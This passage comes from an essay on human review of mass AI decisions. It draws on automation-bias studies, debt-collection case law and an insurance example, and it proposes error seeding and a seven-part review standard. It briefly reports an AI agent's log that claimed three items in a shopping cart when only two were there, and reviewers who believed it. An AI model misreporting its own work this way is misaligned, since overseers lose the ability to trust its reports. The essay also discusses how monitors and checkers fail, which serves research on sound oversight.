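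People may not read a record even when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants judged an AI system's fact-checks and could open the underlying documents in the same window. They clicked on these sources only 22–28% of the time. Participants named the documents as the most useful information in every version of the experiment, but they used them less when the system also provided a written explanation.

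*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that when ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people checked facts less accurately than they did with no help. This is a problem for any organization that puts an AI summary on top of each file to save its reviewers time. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an explanation can reduce blind trust if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A page reference to a payment that the bank failed to credit would do that, unlike a paragraph assuring the reader that the balance is correct.

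A record of the machine's own steps has the same weakness as a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web. In one test, a participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to an online shopping cart, when the cart contained only two. When the researchers redesigned the display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. Many said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

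### Deciding before the machine does

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may just look for reasons to agree with it. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors who diagnosed skin conditions with AI. The doctors' accuracy generally held up when the AI was wrong. But both groups deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

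In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants interpreted each image on their own before seeing any AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points when the suggestion was wrong. The two experiments used different images, readers and software, so deciding first can't explain the whole gap, but it appears to keep most of the benefit of good advice and avoid much of the damage from bad advice.

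Forcing reviewers to think first adds work, and *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people rate systems that do this less favorably. A collection lawyer would have to decide from the statements and contract whether a debt justified a lawsuit before opening the draft complaint, which is impossible at several hundred complaints a day.

### Mistakes that rarely come up

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a real review queue would. About 22% of the drafts in the patient-message study were faulty, as were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the altered ChatGPT suggestions. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, suggests reviewers do worse when errors are rarer.

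In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same pattern with mammograms, baggage images and driving hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) explain that people also become quicker to answer that nothing is there when targets are rare (*Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*). Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

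Suppose 98% of the files in a queue are sound, so 20 in every 1,000 are defective. A reviewer who misses 7% of the defective files lets one or two through, and a reviewer who misses 30% lets six through. Reading a contract is different from searching an image, and the doctors in the patient-message study missed far more than 30% of errors even though errors were common. Because errors are rarer in a real queue, reviewers would miss a larger share of them than experiments with common errors suggest.

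An organization should still want a more accurate machine, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If 500 of 1,000 files were defective and reviewers missed 7% of them, 35 bad files would get through. If only 10 were defective and reviewers missed 30%, three would.

Skipping checks can be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as a reviewer of financial statements and told it that each check took 3 minutes and each missed error would lose 10 hours. A full review took nine checks, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of statements had an error. At 2%, the expected loss from checking nothing is 12 minutes per statement, less than half the time a full review takes. A collection firm could make the same calculation, but it might leave out most of the harm from a wrong lawsuit, because that harm falls on the person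 it sues.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This method also increased false alarms. Since making people respond more slowly did not help, a minimum review time may not achieve much by itself.

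Reviewers' alertness after seeing a mistake also seems to fade quickly. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

### Ben Green's objection

If people miss this much, a law that requires human review could do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. An agency that gets complaints about its risk scores can answer that an official approves every decision. The official then takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of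 catching. In a Slate opinion piece quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author warned against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to AI harm. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

People and algorithms can do better together than either does alone, even if the people miss many errors. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when they chose which cases to investigate. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers did not follow its predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills calculated that workers and algorithm together would outperform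 the algorithm alone.

This is strong evidence against the idea that officials inevitably become rubber stamps. But the child-protection workers made the decision themselves with an extra piece of information, whereas the lawyer in *Bock* approved a finished product. The trial was also not designed to count how many of the algorithm's mistakes the workers caught.

Review of finished work can succeed too. Human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. Mistakes were common in those drafts, and someone checking a transcript can usually compare it with a recording or their memory of the conversation. Reviewers of debt complaints see few obvious mistakes and often have nothing independent to check the complaints against.

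Automation bias may also be weaker at work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Some reviewers trust the machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

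The first flaw Green describes therefore doesn't apply to all human review. The second is harder to answer, because an organization that has never measured what its reviewers catch can't know whether its oversight works or only appears to.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Organizations usually know their approval rate, but they can't tell from the rate alone whether a reviewer is carefully reading mostly sound files or carelessly approving many bad ones. The same is true of the 663 approvals out of 673 in *Bock*. A reviewer who rejected every fiftieth file without reading any would have an approval rate of 98%.

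Seeding errors, or planting known mistakes in the queue, can distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose two firms each review 10,000 files and correctly reject 200. Each firm also plants 100 files with known errors. It counts these files separately and removes them before anything goes out.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real files reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real files rejected | 200 | 200 |
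| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 100 | 91 | 20 |
| Estimated defective files in the queue | 220 | 1,000 |
| Estimated defective files approved | 20 | 800 |

Each estimate of the total number of defective files is the number caught divided by the share of seeded errors caught. Firm B's reviewers catch one in five seeded errors, so the 200 defective files they rejected are probably about a fifth of the total. Firm B is sending out 40 times as many defective files as Firm A, even though the two firms have the same approval rate.

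If reviewers also reject files without defects, someone has to check the rejections first and count only the correct ones. Using more seeds makes the estimate more precise. With 20 caught out of 100, the true detection rate is probably between 13% and 29%, which would put the number of defective files between about 700 and 1,500. With 2 caught out of 10, the rate could be from 6% to 51%, a range too wide to be much help. A small firm could combine its results over several months to get enough seeds.

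The seeded errors also have to resemble the real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In a debt case, a missing contract of sale is an omission, so a firm that seeds only wrong names and balances won't learn whether its lawyers notice a missing document. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

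Lawyers will be unable to catch some seeded errors, such as a wrong balance that matches the only summary they see. A score of zero on these errors would point to missing records rather than an inattentive lawyer. The firm should still count the misses, because the person being sued is unprotected either way.

Planting errors can also improve review if reviewers get feedback. After the first three tasks in the coding experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They caught 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that occasional known targets, with feedback after each one, reduced misses in visual search. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target planted most often, so reviewers at a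 firm that plants only bankruptcies will probably improve most at finding bankruptcies.

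## A standard for human review of high-volume AI decisions

None of the judges in the debt-collection cases knew what share of mistakes the lawyers caught, so they had to assess each review from other evidence, such as the records the lawyer had seen. The table lists that evidence alongside the results. The figures for Hanna and Forster & Garbus are the CFPB's allegations.

| Case | Volume | Time per file | Records the lawyer saw | Approval rate | Who chose to proceed | Proof of review | Outcome |
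|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clomon* | About a million debtors a year | None | None | None | Agency's computer | None | Lawyer lost |
| *Avila* | 270,000 letters a year | None | None | None | Non-lawyer staff | None | Lawyer lost |
| *Nielsen* | 2,000 accounts a month | 3 seconds | A line of client data, standard agreement | Unknown | Client | Initialed checklist | Lawyer lost |
| *Miller* | 211 letters in a day | Unknown | Seven items from another firm | Unknown | Lawyer, relying on others | No log entry before the suit | Firm lost |
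| *Bock* | 673 complaints in a day | 4 seconds | Client's data summary | 98.5% | Lawyer, after staff and software | Timed computer log | Firm lost before the trial judge |
| Hanna | 350,000 suits in five years | Up to a minute | Mostly the draft complaint | Unknown | Non-lawyer staff | Unknown | Settled |
| Forster & Garbus | 45,621 suits in 2014 | A minute or two | Client's data | Over 90% for one partner | Partner, then associate | Signature | Settled |
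| *Weltman* | 4.2 million letters in six years | None | Samples of accounts | None | Software following lawyers' rules | Policies and audits | Firm won |
| *Felberbaum* | Unknown | Possibly under a minute | Sale documents, account data, statements | Unknown | Lawyer | Affidavit, unclear log | Firm won |

### Records and judgment mattered more than time

Review time does not reliably predict which firms win. Weltman won even though its lawyers spent no time on individual accounts before sending letters, while the firm in *Miller* lost even though its two partners could have spent more than four minutes on each letter. Volume does not reliably predict the outcome either. In the *Bock* opinion, McNulty mentioned a Maryland case in which one lawyer was counsel of record in about 11,668 other collection suits. The judge in that case dismissed the claim because the consumer had not alleged enough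 about how the lawyer and the firm reviewed their cases.

Records explain more. In every case that a firm or lawyer lost, the lawyer had seen no original records of the individual debt. The lawyer in *Felberbaum* swore that he had read the sale documents and statements and reached his own conclusions from them, and his firm won. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit restated what a lawyer's information should make it possible to determine before a letter goes out:

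- whether the debtor is bankrupt
- whether the information is inconsistent or incomplete
- whether the debtor has to pay
- whether this is the right person

A client's summary can't establish that the person has to pay.

This pattern appears in a handful of cases. *Felberbaum* depended on an affidavit that the consumer could not disprove, and *Weltman* does not fit the pattern at all.

### Where Nielsen and Weltman part ways

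Rovner (2002), in *Ann L. Nielsen v. David D. Dickerson*, gave seven reasons for ruling against Dickerson. Three also apply to Weltman, because its lawyers did not open individual files, its checks required no individual judgment, and its letters came from a template.

Rovner's other reasons concerned Dickerson's dependence on his client, which chose the debtors, handled their replies, paid him a flat fee and never asked him to sue. Weltman ran a real collection business of its own, but that is irrelevant to whether anyone had checked a particular balance.

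Dickerson had also done some process-level work, such as reading the standard card agreement, but Rovner considered it minor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio gave Weltman's lawyers full credit for similar work on a much larger scale.

A company that only audits its AI system could cite *Weltman*, but that was one trial court's ruling about letters. The company would be safer claiming only the review it did. Process-level review can support a statement that experts designed and tested the system, but not that an expert considered the recipient's case.

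### Seven requirements

This proposed standard is for organizations that say a person reviews their AI system's decisions. It combines requirements from the cases with one from the experiments, and no court has adopted it as a whole.

1. The evidence behind the AI's output is available, and the reviewer opens it.
2. A named reviewer has the competence and the power to refuse.
3. The workload leaves time for the review that the organization claims.
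4. Automated checks replace a person's reading only where the organization has measured their accuracy.
5. The organization logs which records the reviewer opened and the reasons for the decision.
6. The organization tests how many errors its reviewers catch.
7. The organization tells people that a human reviewed their case only if one did.

The requirement that reviewers see the **evidence** comes from *Miller* and *Bock*, where the lawyers saw only summaries. For an insurance denial, the evidence would include the medical notes and the plan's terms. An auditor can draw 50 finished cases at random and check whether each file held the records that could have shown the decision to be wrong, and whether the reviewer opened them. A company could cheat by defining the file narrowly, so someone outside the team that runs the system should write the list of required records. If an essential record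 is missing, the reviewer should be able to stop the decision.

**Competence and power.** In *Avila*, the court accepted that a lawyer may act on an assistant's recommendation if the lawyer's approval is real. Similarly, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines warn that adding a person who can't overturn an AI system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk category. The paper also argues that a regulator can verify this power no better than a client can. That seems too pessimistic, because an auditor can look at past refusals, bonuses and discipline records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure overruling the machine does not hurt their careers.

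A company might try to escape this requirement by sending the work to a contractor. The 2016 order in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, addresses this by also covering outside lawyers whom the firm hires to sue in other states.

A named reviewer may take the blame for a badly designed system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's navigation display showed which station had control of the steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*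 (2025) also warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures outside their control. The organization should therefore name both the reviewer of each case and a senior person who answers for the system's design and staffing.

**Workload.** An auditor can easily repeat the arithmetic in *Avila* and *Bock* for any review team by timing experienced reviewers as they carefully read a sample of files, then comparing the result with the team's actual staffing and logs. Reviewers can meet a time target without reading, however, by leaving files open. *LAAF* (2026) warns that review turns into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or when the AI's output reads fluently. Fluency was hardly a problem with the clumsy template in *Bock*, but a language model can write a persuasive denial for every file.

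American railroad rules, as Crootof and colleagues explain, call for companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. An AI operator could do the same by recording, for example, that it expects a review to take four minutes and catch 60% of errors, then checking both figures.

**Automated checks.** The orders against Hanna and Forster & Garbus allowed automated checks for bankruptcy if the method had proved reliable, but did not define reliability. An organization can test each check on files with known answers, publish the rates of misses and false alarms, and repeat the test whenever the software changes. The most likely abuse is to take a check with a good record on one task and use it for another.

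**Logs and reasons.** The log in *Felberbaum* did not show which documents the lawyer had opened or for how long. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, calls for a fuller record of the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any changes. The reviewer should add a sentence or two of reasons when deciding, not after a complaint arrives. An auditor should check for stock phrases by looking for identical reasons across different cases. *AOS* also treats the lack of an available reviewer as a failure that needs a plan, such as using another approver or a safe fallback. For a denial of care, the safe fallback is usually to keep paying until someone can review the case.

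**Tests.** None of the collection firms had to measure what its lawyers caught, so the evidence for this requirement comes from the experiments with planted errors. A manager could make the results look good by planting obvious mistakes or warning the staff. Someone independent should choose the errors, include some missing documents, and keep the test dates secret.

The requirement of **honest notices** comes from *Clomon* and *Greco*, and an auditor can check it by comparing the notices with the logs. The main risk is vague wording. "Our clinical team is involved in every decision" could mean that a doctor read the file or that a doctor approved the software three years ago. A disclaimer can also contradict the rest of the letter. McNulty compared a lawyer's letter that denies any lawyer's involvement to René Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe". A denial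 letter would be just as confusing if it carried both a doctor's signature and a note that no doctor had read the file.

### An example with 10,000 denials a day

Suppose an insurer's AI system denies 10,000 claims a day, and 200 of those denials (2%) are wrong. The insurer could have people review every denial, or it could have software flag the riskiest 15%, which contain 70% of the errors, and have people review only those. Each review takes four minutes, and reviewers work seven hours a day. They catch 60% of the errors in the denials they review and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct ones.

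| Per day | Review everything | Review flagged cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Denials reviewed | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong denials among them | 200 | 140 |
| Hours of review | 667 | 100 |
| Reviewers needed | 95 | 14 |
| Wrong denials stopped | 120 | 84 |
| Wrong denials that go out | 80 | 116 |
| Correct denials reversed by mistake | 98 | 14 |

Reviewing only the flagged denials takes about 1.2 hours for each error stopped. Reviewing the other 8,500 denials takes 567 more hours and stops 36 more errors, or nearly 16 hours for each. The real gap is probably wider, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and only 0.7% of the unflagged denials are wrong, compared with about 9% of the flagged ones. Still, 36 errors a day is a lot if each one would deny someone necessary treatment.

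The number of reviewers needed also depends on the assumption of four minutes per case. If a careful reading of the records takes ten minutes, reviewing every case requires 238 people and reviewing only the flagged cases requires 36. An insurer that employs 14 would then be claiming a review that its staff don't have time to do.

The insurer in this example does not know that its unflagged denials include 60 errors a day. It could estimate the number by auditing a random sample of 200 unflagged denials each day. Auditors need to be more thorough than ordinary reviewers, so suppose they take 12 minutes per file. The audit would then add 40 hours of work a day, or about six people.

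A single day's audit gives only a very rough estimate of the number of errors. If the auditors find one error in 200 files, the true number among all 8,500 could be from 1 to 234. After 20 working days they will have read 4,000 files and found about 28 errors, which implies about 60 a day, with a plausible range of 40 to 86. If the auditors missed 40% of errors, they would find only 17 and estimate 36 a day.

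Over the same 20 days, the insurer plants 100 known errors among the flagged cases, and reviewers catch 60, so their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Since they stop 84 real errors a day, they are probably missing between 38 and 83 a day, with 56 as the best estimate. Adding the 60 a day from the audit gives about 116 wrong denials going out each day.

It should also plant some errors before the software selects outputs to flag, because even excellent reviewers can't correct a denial that the software never sends them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

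Under the cheaper plan, the insurer could not tell the 8,500 people with unflagged denials that a person had reviewed their cases. If the denials were for lack of medical necessity, Arizona's law would prohibit the plan, because it requires a medical director to review each such denial.

### Where the comparison with debt collection breaks down

The attorney-involvement doctrine punishes false impressions, so the insurer could satisfy the honesty requirement by printing "No person has reviewed this decision" at the top of every letter. Under the logic of *Greco*, it could then skip the other requirements, and it would still send the 200 wrong denials. A duty of care would require the insurer to take reasonable steps to avoid those errors, whatever it told people. The requirements about evidence, workload and testing therefore need their own legal basis, such as a statute, a contract or a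 professional rule like Rule 11.

There is a good argument for such a duty. A collection lawyer openly works for the creditor, while an insurer or a benefits office is supposed to decide a claim according to the terms of the policy or program. People have more reason to expect care from an organization judging their case than from an opponent suing them.

AI decisions can also take effect faster. A debtor gets a complaint and some time to answer it before a court can order payment. A driver whose account an algorithm suspends loses work immediately, and a patient may have to leave a nursing home before an appeal is over. The difference is smaller in practice, since most debt defendants never respond. But it still means AI operators should have someone review a harmful decision before it takes effect.

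Reviews may also differ in purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, taking responsibility and respecting the dignity of the person affected. They criticize policymakers who add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. They call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want lawmakers to state the person's role and then regulate the whole system, including its displays, training and incentives.

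The seven requirements are mainly about correcting errors, so they would be a poor measure of a review meant to give someone a hearing. An applicant might reasonably want a person to listen to their explanation even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than that person, and planted errors would not test whether the reviewer listened.

Enforcement is likely to be weak in both fields. A patient who loses care has an obvious injury, but someone suing over a false promise of review may still have to prove that believing the promise made a difference. Attorney-client privilege should be less of an obstacle, because a doctor's or hiring manager's reasons are not legal advice. A company could still try to keep its test results confidential by having its lawyers commission the tests, so a law that requires testing should also require disclosure of the results.

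Penalties would have to be much larger than in the debt cases. The insurer saves 567 hours a day by reviewing only flagged cases. At $60 an hour, that is worth about $34,000 a day, or $8.8 million over 260 working days, which is nearly three times Hanna's entire penalty for five years of lawsuits.

### When reviewing the process is enough

Some writers think approving each decision is often the wrong goal. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that AI agents should do routine work without approval, because people review badly when requests are frequent or rushed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, whose approval is a necessary step, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. It argues that real monitoring can provide better oversight than approving every result without properly reviewing it.

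Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns this into a set of tests. The framework is for software security, where AI systems write, defend and attack programs. It limits how much a machine may do alone according to:

- how serious a mistake would be
- whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly
- whether there is time for a competent review
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs

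Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because a mistake that someone can undo is only a setback. Ghanem argues that, for suitable actions, setting limits in advance and auditing a sample afterward catches more errors than asking people to approve a large number of actions one by one. The argument is plausible and fits the experiments on rare errors, but Ghanem does not test it on decisions about insurance, jobs or debts.

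Under these tests, the level of review those decisions need depends on the outcome. A bank that blocks a suspicious card payment has to act in seconds and can lift the block after a phone call, so process-level review makes sense. Letting AI approve insurance claims also makes sense, since the patient gets the treatment and the insurer can audit its own losses. A denial of nursing care can do lasting harm within days, and there is usually time to read the file first, so it should get file-level review from a person who can refuse to approve it.

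A demand letter like Weltman's falls in between. It doesn't take anyone's money, and a recipient can dispute it, but some people will pay a wrong balance to avoid trouble. Process-level review should be enough if the firm audits enough accounts to find recurring errors, a person reads the records and promptly answers each dispute, and the letter plainly states that nobody has checked the account. A lawsuit is different because ignoring it can lead to a judgment and then garnished wages.

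The case for reading every file also weakens as AI improves. If only 10 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, reviewers who caught 60% of the errors would stop six in 667 hours, or one every 111 hours. Staff might do more good by spending much of that time on appeals, where people bring evidence that the system never had. An insurer should have to show that its error rate is that low before cutting back on review, and the audit has to continue afterward.

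### Using a second AI as a checker

A second AI system could read all 10,000 files in full, which no affordable human team could do. It could add up payments, look for missing documents, compare a denial with the plan's terms, and show the reviewer the relevant page. The Los Angeles court is already working on broadly similar AI support.

The danger is that both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose 9,000 of the denials are easy cases and 1,000 are hard, and the first AI gets 90 of the easy cases and 110 of the hard ones wrong. Suppose also that the checker misses 5% of errors in easy cases and 55% in hard ones, which averages 10% across all 10,000 files. The checker would miss about 65 of the 200 errors, because the first AI's errors are concentrated in the hard cases, where the checker is also weak. If the two systems failed independently, it would be expected to miss 10% of the errors,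 or 20.

Ghanem expresses this with a formula from earlier research on software reliability:

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the first system makes an error in a given case, and t is the chance that the checker would miss it. E[b] and E[t] are their averages over all cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the two tend to be high in the same cases. In the example, the averages are 2% and 10%, which multiply to 0.2%, and the covariance adds 0.45 percentage points.

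An organization can measure the problem by comparing how often the checker misses the first system's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. In the example, those rates are 32.5% and 10%, a ratio of 3.25. A ratio of 1 would mean the two systems fail independently. The same test works for a human reviewer, who may also struggle with the hard cases or defer to the first system.

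Buying the checker from another company helps only partly, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. Ghanem cites a study in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. A third found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Beyond accuracy* cautions that agreement among its own test configurations is not independent evidence, because they all came from one model family.

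Simple software is sometimes a better checker than a second AI. A program that adds up a payment history does not share a language model's patterns of error, though it can find only the errors its designers thought of. Any checker also needs evidence that the first system did not produce. A second AI that reads only the first one's summary is in the same position as the lawyer in *Bock* with his two screens.

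A second AI can therefore do much of the searching and comparing, and it can choose which files people read if the organization tests those choices. In the insurance example, a checker that flagged 90% of errors instead of 70%, with the same 1,500 files, would let reviewers stop 108 errors a day instead of 84. But the second AI's approval should not count as human review, and reviewers should form their own view of the records before they see its verdict.

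Ghanem would leave people three jobs that more machine checking can't replace: deciding what the system should do, answering for its results, and stopping it if necessary. None of these requires a person to approve each case. The first matters most if the rule itself is wrong. If an insurer's list of accepted tests leaves out one that patients need, two AI systems that apply the list correctly will agree on every wrongful denial until someone with authority changes the list.
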